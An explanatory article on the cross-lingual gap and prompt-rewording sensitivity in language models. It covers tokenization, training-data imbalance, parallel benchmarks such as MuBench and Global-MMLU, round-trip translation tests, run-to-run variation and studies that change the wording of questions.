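# Why language models do worse when the same task is put in another language or in other words

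## What counts as the same task, and how a drop is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, following patterns in the very large body of writing its developers used to train it. The answer can change with the language or wording of the request. Suppose someone asks in English which network originally aired the television series *Homeland*, and the model gives the correct answer, Showtime. When they ask which network *Homeland* premiered on, the model answers HBO. When they ask in Italian, "Su quale rete ha debuttato *Homeland*?", it answers NBC.

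The second question is a reformulation of the first. A reformulation changes the wording or layout of a request without changing its meaning or correct answer. The third question is a translation. The cross-lingual gap is the difference between a model's scores on the same tasks in one language, usually English, and in another. Measuring either effect takes care because rewording or translating a task can alter it unnoticed, and a model may give different answers to an identical question.

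Research on both effects began with fill-in-the-blank sentences. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang and colleagues, 2019) searched for better wordings than the usual hand-written ones and raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%, so any single wording gives only a lower bound on what a model can recall. *Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) used such sentences in 53 languages to test mBERT, an early Google model trained on the 104 largest Wikipedias. In 32 of the languages, mBERT scored below 60% of its English result on the same facts. Its answers also varied with the language. When asked in which country something "was created", it most often named Japan in English and Italy in Italian. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021), the source of the *Homeland* wordings, found that BERT-large, a relative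 of mBERT, gave the same answer to only 61.1% of pairs of equivalent English sentences. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022) found even less agreement between rewordings in 45 other languages. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) then compared the languages with one another. In the BLOOM family of models, a fivefold increase in size raised accuracy from about 21% to 26% but raised agreement between languages by only about 2 points. All of these models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and their scores can't be used to estimate those of current models.

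### Tokens, training text and the forms an answer takes

Before a model processes a request, software cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed list of words and word fragments. Developers build the list from a sample of text and give frequent strings their own entries. Most such samples are mainly English, so a common English word is usually one token, while words in other languages more often break into several. Kassner and colleagues point out that mBERT's list contains "Hamburg", but the French "Hambourg" splits into "Ham" and "bourg". Text in a language that is rare in the sample therefore takes up more of the model's limited input, and costs more where the provider charges by the token. Tokenization can also distort test scores. When mBERT had to fill a blank with a name of several tokens and could choose any tokens, Kassner and colleagues recorded an average precision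 of 3%. When it only had to rank a list of candidate names, the figure was 17%.

The training text is uneven for a similar reason. Developers take much of it from the public web, which has more text in English than in any other language. Languages with a lot of text available for training are called high-resource, and those with little are called low-resource. The number of speakers doesn't reliably predict which group a language belongs to. Swahili, for example, has tens of millions of speakers but usually counts as low-resource. According to Qi and colleagues' summary of the earliest tests, models recalled fewer than 10% of the facts in languages other than English and a handful of high-resource European languages.

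Many current models write a reasoning trace before the final answer. The trace may be in a different language from the question, so researchers can also examine it when an answer is wrong, but it is not a record of the model's computation. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) study traces as text that users and auditors read and act on, without claiming that traces reflect how the model reached its answer.

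An answer is easy to mark when it is a letter or a number. For free text, researchers often use a model judge, which is a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and found them correct, but warn that aliases and partial names could cause errors. A judge that reads Swahili less well than English would produce a gap in scores between the two languages even if the answers were equally good.

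An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a program that edits files. Evaluators often grade the state in which the agent leaves the files or a database.

### When two requests are equivalent

Even within one language, two wordings rarely mean exactly the same thing. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) makes this point about paraphrases and argues that there is no theoretical reason for a model to assign more similar probabilities to two paraphrases than to a sentence and its translation. For tests with a marked answer, it is enough that both versions have the same correct answers and give the same information relevant to finding them. Elazar and colleagues use the term "quasi-paraphrase" for this looser relation. "Originally aired on" and "premiered on" qualify, although the two verbs differ slightly in meaning.

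In mathematics, a program can partly check that a reworded problem is still the same task. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to reword each problem, with instructions to keep every number, formula, unit and constraint. A program then rejected any version whose numbers did not match the original's. The paper also edits the numbers in a separate test, but that produces a new problem with a new answer.

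For other questions, deciding whether a paraphrase asks the same thing takes more judgement. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases, then removed any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a smaller model checked that the original and the paraphrase each logically followed from the other. Human readers checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that both questions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. That leaves up to 8% of pairs in doubt on some datasets, which matters because the average changes in accuracy that the paper reports are mostly below 5 points. Unfiltered paraphrases are less reliable. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, in *State of What Art?*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo, by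 now an old model, reword task instructions, and human checkers accepted 90% of the results on one benchmark and 84% on another.

Translation can introduce further problems. A reader in Italy could reasonably take the Italian question about *Homeland* to be about Italian television, where a different channel may have shown the series first. English uses "in" before the names of countries, but French needs "à Chypre", "au Mexique" or "en Inde", so a single French template is ungrammatical with some correct answers. Such problems do not always affect scores much. Kassner and colleagues found that precision rose only from 5.4% to 6.2% after native speakers corrected 14 of the Hindi templates.

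The text around a question is also part of the request. Many tests keep the English labels "Question:" and "Answer:" around questions in other languages. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that this mismatch lowers the probability the model assigns to the first words of an answer, which distorts scores based on those probabilities.

An effect of wording can be mistaken for an effect of language. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), five models responded to 62 political statements in English, Spanish and French. Only Mistral Large showed a reliable shift on the economic scale between English and Spanish with the official wording, but four of the five models did with a paraphrased questionnaire. A researcher who tested only one wording per language would have drawn a conclusion about Spanish that depended on which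 questionnaire they used.

### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right. Consistency is how often it gives the same answer to equivalent versions of a question, whether or not the answer is right. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in English and 80 right in Swahili, it makes 10 errors in English and 20 in Swahili. If it also gets all 10 of the questions it missed in English wrong in Swahili, it is right in both languages on 80 questions. If it gets no question wrong in both languages, it is right in both on 100 − 10 − 20 = 70. The two accuracy scores only narrow this number to between 70 and 80.

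| Outcome, out of 100 questions | Errors overlap as much as possible | Errors never overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 80 | 70 |
| Right in English only | 10 | 20 |
| Right in Swahili only | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong in both | 10 | 0 |
| Same answer in both | 80 to 90 | 70 |

The cross-lingual gap is 10 points in either case, but the number of questions the model answers correctly in only one language rises from 10 when the errors overlap fully to 30 when they never overlap. The model answers ten of those 30 correctly in Swahili but not in English, which a simple lack of ability in Swahili cannot explain. The last row gives a range because, when a question is wrong in both languages, the two wrong answers may or may not match. Qi and colleagues count a matching wrong answer as consistent because it suggests that the languages draw on the same stored association. In their example,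 BLOOM-3b completed one sentence with the same mistake in English, Spanish and Vietnamese but not in Hungarian or Greek.

Diskind and colleagues point out that a model that answers every version of every question correctly must also be perfectly consistent. This assumes that each question has one correct answer. Elazar and colleagues left relations such as "shares a border with" out of their consistency score because a model may name Albania as Greece's neighbor in one wording and Bulgaria in another, and be right both times. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. In the same study, a rule that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate.

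Even when accuracy is below 100%, it sets a minimum for consistency. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right in each of two languages, at least 90 of its answers must match; if it gets 60 right in each, only 20 must. A more accurate model will therefore tend to look more consistent even if its answers are no steadier once accuracy is accounted for. Comparing the consistency of models or methods is only informative when their accuracy is equal. Diskind and colleagues hold accuracy equal by comparing pairs of answers separately according to whether both, one or neither is right.

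### Run-to-run variation as the baseline

A model's answer can also change when someone repeats a request exactly. The main cause is deliberate random sampling. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the software always takes the likeliest token, which should, at least in theory, make the output deterministic (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025).

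Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of this variation to server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). Providers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes with traffic, which slightly alters the rounding in the arithmetic. Where two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) had already found that accuracy varied across 20 identical runs at temperature zero.

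How much results vary from run to run depends on the task. *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of models built mainly for Arabic, reports three runs of every test. Almost 90% of the scores varied by less than 1 point, but on one test of 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2 points. Agents' results vary more. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two identical runs of a coding agent at temperature zero disagreed on 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5%. Open-ended work can vary far more. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sort the same 1,000 customer comments into themes. Identical runs differed by 0.765 on average, on a scale from 0 (all themes matched) to 1 (none matched).

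One run per condition can therefore put two systems in the wrong order. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each set-up 30 times. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require combining several facts, o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs, so a single comparison would fail to show its lead about one time in eight. The choice of questions adds a separate error, which *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts at about 3.4 points either way for a test of 1,000 questions. Using the same questions in both languages reduces that error, but each condition still needs repeated runs.

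A model's answers can vary even when the prompt is repeated word for word, so a difference counts as an effect of wording only if it exceeds that variation. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares the two for 42 models on open-ended prompts. Answers to one repeated prompt had an average similarity of 0.821, and answers across paraphrases had 0.781, so rewording lowered similarity by only 0.04.

An effect attributed to a more specific change, such as translation, should in turn be larger than the effect of rewording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, and chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias. Translating a question also rewords it, so Sun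 and colleagues used English paraphrases as a control. In every combination they tested, reasoning traces for two English wordings agreed more closely than traces for English and another language, so in that case changing the language had an effect beyond rewording.

Work on agents also often uses two scores based on repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share solved in all k. Suppose an agent makes three attempts at each of four tasks and succeeds three times on the first, twice on the second, once on the third and never on the fourth. Half of its attempts succeed, but its pass@3 is 75% and its pass^3 is 25%. The gap between the two scores widens as k grows. If every attempt at a task has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 99.2%, and the chance that all three succeed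 is 51.2%. The chance that all of eight attempts succeed is only 16.8%.

Pass@k is useful when something can pick out a correct attempt, as a test suite can for code. A booking service that must get every customer's request right needs pass^k, which Bagal and colleagues associate with τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents. Pass@k can also overstate the ability of a model that is guessing, since ten blind guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94% of the time. Faghih and colleagues compute the same two shares over wordings instead of repetitions, counting the questions a model answers correctly in at least one version and those it answers correctly in all of them. They always took the most likely token so that they could attribute differences to wording alone. This may not have removed all run-to-run variation from the four GPT models they tested, which run on OpenAI's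 servers.

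## The same questions in many languages

Most measurements of the cross-lingual gap come from parallel benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that appear in every language tested, with one answer key for all of them. If option B is correct in English, it should also be correct in Tamil. The makers usually start from an English test, translate the questions and answer options, and have people or another model check the result. Many of these benchmarks are based on MMLU, a 2020 collection of four-option exam questions on subjects from law to high-school chemistry. Global-MMLU extends MMLU to 42 languages, OpenAI's MMMLU is a human translation of it, and MMLU-ProX is a translation of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

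### MuBench

*MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates twelve English tests into 61 languages, which together are the native languages of over 60% of the world's population. Its 3.9 million items cover factual recall, common sense, exam knowledge, scientific reasoning and whether one sentence follows from another.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, translated the items. The researchers first put tags around each part of an item so that a program could detect a missing answer option. GPT-4o then translated each item back into English, scored from 1 to 5 how well the meaning had survived, and scored how free the translation was of stray English. It retranslated items that scored below 3. Finally, it flagged items that might not suit another culture. When an item failed in one language, the researchers removed it from all 61. This kept the sets identical, but MMLU lost 12% of its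 questions and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, lost 28%.

Most of the models that Han and colleagues tested are base models, whose training stops before developers teach them to follow instructions. For most tests, they joined the question to each answer option and counted the most probable text as the model's choice. Several of the models date from 2024, but the Qwen3 family is from 2025 and comes in five sizes, so it is the most useful for seeing the effect of size. The table gives the cross-lingual gap in points. Size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, in billions (B).

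| Test | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 30.5 | 24.8 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| BMLAMA (factual recall) | 32.2 | 28.5 | 26.9 | 24.7 | 21.1 |
| HellaSwag (how does a scene continue?) | 21.3 | 28.3 | 29.6 | 28.0 | 25.9 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 5.4 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| WinoGrande (who or what does a word refer to?) | 6.2 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

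The gap almost disappears on MultiNLI and shrinks by a third on BMLAMA, but it more than doubles on WinoGrande. Part of the reason is that a model scoring near chance in English can't score much lower in other languages. WinoGrande has two options per question, so guessing gives 50%. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 56.9% in English and 50.7% on average across languages, which left little room for a larger gap. The 14B model scored 72.7% and 57.7%, so the English score rose more than twice as much as the average. Han and colleagues conclude that the gap starts to close only when a model approaches the maximum score in English. A small gap can therefore mean that a model is good in every language or bad in every language, so the gap should always be read next to the English score.

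MuBench also has a consistency measure. For two languages l and l′ and a set of N questions, it is

MLC(l, l′) = (questions on which the model picks the same option in l and l′) / N.

*MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the work, gives averages for each model. On BMLAMA, Qwen3-14B picked the same option 49.8% of the time across all language pairs and 59.7% of the time when one of the two languages was English. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, the figures were 61.0% and 68.1%. Agreement was higher within language families than between them, and nearly perfect between Croatian and Serbian. Word order and the way a language builds its words made little difference to agreement.

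Because consistency rises with accuracy, Han and colleagues divide it by the average accuracy of the two languages before they look for such patterns. This correction fails for models that guess. On MultiNLI, which has three possible answers, the 1B version of Gemma 3 was right 32.7% of the time, no better than chance, yet its consistency was 86.2%, most likely because it gave nearly every item the same label. Qwen3-14B was right 81.6% of the time and consistent 80.8% of the time. Dividing consistency by accuracy gives about 2.6 for Gemma and 1.0 for Qwen. The corrected measure is more informative on BMLAMA, where an item can have ten options and a fixed answering habit is less likely to be mistaken for shared knowledge.

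A last variant mixes languages within one item. Starting from the English version, the researchers gave the instructions, the question and the answer options each a 50% chance of being replaced with text in another language. Small models often scored higher on these mixtures than on their average over single languages, since about half of the material was still English. Larger models scored lower on the mixtures than on that average. Han and colleagues take this to mean that better multilingual ability does not bring better handling of mixed input. Some of the trend is arithmetic, though, because the leftover English can add less when a model's average is closer to its English score. The mixtures are also artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. Few bilingual people would write a question in Tagalog and its options in Russian, Thai and Chinese.

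### Scores of current models

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, an undated documentation page, lists Global-MMLU results by language for the company's late-2026 models. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score. The table shows about half of the languages on the page.

| Model | Spanish | French | Chinese | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
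| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Claude Fable 5.2 loses between 0.2% and 0.6% in the high-resource languages, 0.6% to 0.8% in Indonesian, Hindi and Bengali, and 0.8% to 1.5% in Swahili and Yoruba. These losses are much smaller than the gaps of the Qwen3 base models, but the set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. For example, the Claude models wrote long reasoning traces before they answered, at the highest effort setting. The figures also leave out questions that a safety filter blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7% of the total for any one score. That maximum is larger than Fable 5.2's loss in any listed language, so the order of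 its languages means little, except perhaps that Yoruba comes last.

When a model's English score is high, a small loss in another language can noticeably increase its mistakes. A model that scores 95% in English and keeps 98.5% of that score in another language gets 93.6%, so its share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 6.4%, an increase of more than a quarter. With an English score of 90%, the Haiku figure for Yoruba would mean 21.7% wrong answers instead of 10%.

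Other published results are less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, gives an average of 94.0% over all 42 languages of Global-MMLU, against 93.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 89.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. Such averages can hide poor results in the weakest languages, because a drop of 20 points in two of the 42 would lower the average by less than one point. Google's model card for Gemma 4 on Hugging Face gives only one MMMLU figure for each model size. Wizwand, a site that collects published results, has a page called *Multilingual Language Understanding on MMLU ProX-Lite*, which covers a shortened version of MMLU-ProX. It lists scores for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model OpenAI released in 2025, of 77.4% in English, 77.8% in German, 75.6% in Bengali and 73.9% in Korean. These scores are second-hand, but they fit a pattern of gaps of a few points in small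 reasoning models.

### Training text, script and size

The amount of training text available in each language explains the broad ordering of languages in all of these results, but not the details, because developers mix the languages in different proportions. Averaged over MuBench's tests, Qwen3-14B scored 59% in English, 46% in Telugu and 39% in Swahili. Gemma 3 27B also scored 59% in English, but 49% in Telugu and 50% in Swahili. The gap between English and Swahili was 20 points for Qwen and 9 for Gemma, so neither model's gap would be a good predictor of the other's.

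Equal amounts of training text don't produce equal scores either. Han and colleagues trained small models of 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens, half English and half Chinese, and the models still did better in English. The researchers attribute this to the dominance of English in the world's data, but the two languages had equal shares here, so differences in text quality or the English origin of the test questions seem likelier causes. In another run with only 10% Chinese, replacing a small part of the training text with English passages and their Chinese translations raised the Chinese scores to the level of a model trained on five times as much Chinese.

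Script seems to matter much less. In Anthropic's results, Yoruba is last and Swahili is near the bottom, though both use the Latin alphabet. Fable 5.2 kept 99.6% of its English score in Arabic, Chinese and Korean, slightly more than in Indonesian or Portuguese. Qwen3-14B did worse in Irish (37%) and Swahili than in Telugu or Greek. These comparisons don't isolate script, since the languages differ in many other ways. A proper test would use the same text in one language, written in two scripts.

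The effect of model size is easiest to judge on questions that models haven't mastered in English. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 3,300 multiple-choice questions from a quiz website in English, French, Italian, Spanish, German and Dutch. The questions cover 110 topics, and the models did well on history and geography but worse on celebrities, music and films. All 30 chose the right diameter for the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only 4 chose correctly when asked what is on the pin that the heroine of *The Hunger Games* receives. Average accuracy was 51% in English and French, 47% in Italian, 46% in German and Spanish, and 45% in Dutch. Guessing would give 25%.

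So even among well-documented European languages there is a gap of about 5 points, and it also appears in models trained on all six languages. Larger models answer more questions correctly, but the gap can stay the same. Apertus, a Swiss model family from 2025, went from 57% to 63% in English and from 54% to 60% in Dutch as its size rose from 8 to 70 billion parameters. The choice of training text had a larger effect than size. Salamandra, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, beat the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 in all six languages, by 9 to 12 points. Mosolova and Seddah scored all models by the probability of each option, without letting them reason first, which may have lowered the scores of models like Qwen3.5 that are tuned for long reasoning traces.

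About half of the models did better in French than in English, although French usually makes up much less of the training text. The quiz site has 8,640 of the questions in French and only 3,300 in all six languages, which suggests that its authors wrote mainly for French players. English may usually lead partly because most benchmarks were first written in English.

### Errors in translation and questions tied to one culture

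A mistranslated question can lower a model's score in one language only, which adds to the measured gap between languages. Han and colleagues had people rate 2,000 MuBench translations in each of 17 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for preserved meaning ranged from 4.1 in Japanese and 4.4 in Chinese to almost 5 in French and Arabic. They also compared GPT-4o's translations of about 100 MMLU questions per language with the human translations in OpenAI's MMMLU. The overall averages were nearly equal, at 4.71 for GPT-4o and 4.74 for people, but GPT-4o did clearly worse in Chinese (3.85 against 4.31). In Japanese, the human translations also averaged only 4.13, so the low Japanese ratings may be due as much to strict raters or the difficulty of the language as to machine translation.

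An average rating doesn't show how often translation errors change the answer to a question, because a stiff but usable sentence and a question with a changed answer can both lower a rating from 5 to 4. Only the changed answer affects the score. The ratings also leave out Swahili, Telugu and Burmese, where gaps tend to be large and GPT-4o had to check its own work. GPT-4o mostly judged its translations more harshly than people did, which is reassuring, but this comparison comes from languages that it translates well.

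Even a low rate of translation errors would matter for the best models. Suppose a model gets 95% of questions right in English, and 2% of the translated questions are so damaged that it can only guess among four options. Its score then falls by 0.02 × (95 − 25) = 1.4 points. If Fable 5.2 scores 95% in English, that is as large as its entire loss in Yoruba, so nobody can tell from the published figure whether the model is slightly weaker in Yoruba or some of the Yoruba questions are faulty. The 20-point gaps of small models can't plausibly come from translation errors alone, because more than a quarter of the questions would have to be unusable. In tests of agents, translation errors can lower scores more, because one mistranslated instruction can make a whole task impossible.

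Scoring rules can also create a gap. On MuBench, where GPT-4o had to produce the exact expected answer, it averaged 77% in Swedish but 65% in German. The model is unlikely to have known so much less German than Swedish. A mismatch between the German instructions and the answer format the scoring program accepted is a more plausible cause, although Han and colleagues only list German among the languages with a drop.

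Culture is a separate problem that even a perfect translation does not remove. MuBench's filter flagged 1.1% of all items, including 2.1% of those from MMLU and 6.3% of those from TruthfulQA. A question about the US Constitution has the same correct answer in every language and may well pass such a filter. But the US Constitution comes up less often in Bengali text than in English text, and Bengali speakers have less reason to ask about it, so a model's score on that question is weak evidence of how well it would serve them. Other questions, such as which number to call in an emergency, have different correct answers in different places, so a single answer key doesn't work for them.

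Test makers can avoid this by collecting questions locally, but then the languages no longer share the same questions. INCLUDE, a benchmark of local exam questions in 44 languages, has this weakness. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, point out that it can test German with driving-licence questions and French with other subjects, so a difference in scores may come from the topics. Anthropic uses MILU, a test of this kind with local content in ten Indian languages and English. Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on it, close to its Global-MMLU result, so its high scores do not depend on translated American exams. The system card has no MILU figures by language, so the size of any gap between languages is unknown.

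### Knowledge, reasoning or language?

Skorobogat and colleagues make a more basic objection, that the usual multilingual benchmarks hardly measure language ability. They tested Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without a reasoning trace, which made six systems. The six ranked in almost the same order on MT-AIME24, a translated mathematics competition, as on an English competition, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be the same order, and 0 no relation). The correlation between INCLUDE, another multilingual test, and the English MMLU-Pro was 0.83. Neither multilingual test agreed with LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The correlations with its ratings for seven languages were −0.09 and −0.26. Reasoning traces raised the benchmark scores greatly but often did not improve the votes.

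The researchers also sorted by hand the errors that Qwen3-235B made in 11 languages. On MT-AIME24, all errors in French, Russian and Thai came from faulty reasoning, not from misreading the question. On INCLUDE, over 96% of the errors in Bengali and Chinese were factual errors. The models almost always wrote their reasoning traces in English, whatever the language of the question.

This is a good reason not to choose a model for Thai customers by its score on translated mathematics. It's a weaker argument against using such tests to measure the cross-lingual gap, because the gap compares a model with itself, so mathematical skill that helps equally in both languages largely cancels out. Sorting errors by type doesn't show whether the change of language caused them. If a model solves a problem in English but makes an algebra mistake when the problem is in Thai, the error counts as one of reasoning,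 even if the switch to Thai caused it. Similarly, a model may get a fact wrong in Bengali but right in English. Parallel tests can reveal such cases, but not whether the knowledge is missing or merely hard to reach. ECLeKTic, a test built on facts documented in a single language, is meant to distinguish the two. Mathematics tests such as PolyMath don't show at which stage the reasoning went wrong.

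Skorobogat and colleagues had models translate 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each result with the original and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passed if it kept at least 80 points out of 100. The judge only has to read English, so it doesn't matter if it is weak in Swahili, and nobody has to write reference translations. Unlike multiple-choice tests, this method requires the tested models to write in each language. The table gives the percentage of texts that passed for models from late 2025 and early 2026. The low-resource chains are Swahili–Arabic–Hausa–Amharic and Portuguese–Quechua–Spanish–Guarani.

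| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning trace | 89.5 | 82.0 | 28.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning trace | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without reasoning trace | 81.3 | 57.7 | 1.0 |

These losses are far larger than those on Global-MMLU, partly because errors add up along the chain. If each of the five translations had the same independent chance of preserving the text well enough, Gemini 3 Flash's 59.2% would correspond to about 90% per translation. A chain's result also doesn't identify which language caused the errors. Gemini 3 Flash passed 78.5% of texts on the African chain but 40.0% on the South American one. The South American losses probably come from Quechua and Guarani, since the other two languages are Spanish and Portuguese.

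Round-trip scores had a correlation of 0.94 with LMArena ratings, which is the main evidence that they track what users want. With only six systems, this means the two rankings differed only in the order of one adjacent pair. The comparison covered Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, all high-resource languages, so nobody has yet checked the method against users' judgements in the languages where its results are worst. A text can also return to English intact after passing through clumsy or impolite Hausa. To address this concern, Skorobogat and colleagues tested the models on 480 further translations full of idioms, ambiguous words and shifts in tone. The models ranked in much the same order as before, but that does not establish how the Hausa would read to a Hausa speaker.

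## The same questions reworded

English-only tests help researchers estimate how much of a cross-lingual gap may come from new wording alone. Researchers have changed English questions in four main ways, not all of which keep the task the same. The table applies them to a problem adapted from *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025): "Sally bought 2 red apples and 3 green apples. How many apples did she buy?"

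| Change | Example | Still the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Answer options labelled (1) and (2) instead of A and B | Yes |
| Synonyms or sentence structure | "Sally purchased 2 red apples and 3 green ones." | Yes, if the new words mean the same |
| New names or numbers in a fixed template | "Omar bought 7 red apples and 5 green apples." | Nearly, with a new name; no, with new numbers |
| Added irrelevant text | "One of the green apples was rather small." | No |

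Only the first two are reformulations. A new name doesn't change the calculation, but new numbers change the answer. Adding an irrelevant sentence leaves the answer at 5, but the reader now has to decide whether to count the small apple.

Discussions of rewording often cite a drop in accuracy of up to 65%. The figure comes from a test in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) in which the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. It therefore measures how well models ignore a distraction, rather than the effect of rewording alone. Models still have trouble with such distractions. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam with and without a red herring, in five repeated rounds. The red herring lowered accuracy, and models that reason by default lost at least as much accuracy as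 the others.

Other studies mix rewording with help or hints. One of the five prompt variants in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) adds three worked examples, and another asks for step-by-step reasoning. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (2026) reports that many models answer "Yes" more often when the question includes a phrase that invites agreement. Such a phrase suggests which answer the user wants without changing the facts being asked about.

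### Results on models from before 2025

The largest early study, by Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), tested 20 models on 39 short language tasks, with more than 175 wordings of the instruction for most tasks and 100 examples per wording. Small edits had large effects, sometimes in opposite directions. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction to write a word without a certain letter lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46. Changing the final full stop of one instruction to a colon raised the accuracy of another model, Nous-Hermes, from 4% to 65%.

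Rewording the questions also changed how the models ranked. In 15 of 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two wordings that put the models in mostly opposite orders. Such reversals are partly due to chance, because 175 wordings form over 15,000 pairs and these are the most extreme. But overall agreement between wordings was also weak on all ten tasks of one benchmark. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest reporting a model's average over many wordings, or its best result if a developer can choose the wording for a product and keep it fixed.

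*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of changing only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the way options are numbered. According to *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), these changes moved accuracy by tens of points.

The main part of *GSM-Symbolic* turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. A program fills in the blanks and calculates the correct answer for each new version. Scores were especially sensitive to new numbers. This could be because a model had seen the original problems in training, or because it finds the new arithmetic harder.

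### Synonyms and sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) studied changes of vocabulary separately from changes of grammar. They tested 23 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. They used MMLU; 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a passage; and AMEGA, 135 open questions about medical cases, whose answers a model judge marks against clinical guidelines.

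For the first kind of change, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words throughout each item with synonyms. It was told to keep the meaning and any technical terms. For the second, a grammar program identified the parts of each sentence and checked which rearrangements were possible, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. Llama then made one of these rearrangements without changing the vocabulary. The table shows the average drop in performance across all models and how closely their ranking matched the original.

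| | MMLU | SQuAD | AMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from synonyms | 7.72 points | 3.38 points | 1.25 of 50 |
| Loss from sentence structure | 1.64 points | 2.72 points | 0.54 of 50 |
| Rank correlation, synonyms | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Rank correlation, sentence structure | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Strong models also scored lower on MMLU when words in the questions were replaced with synonyms. GPT-5 mini dropped 9.3 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash 8.8 and Qwen3-235B 9.4. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of language.

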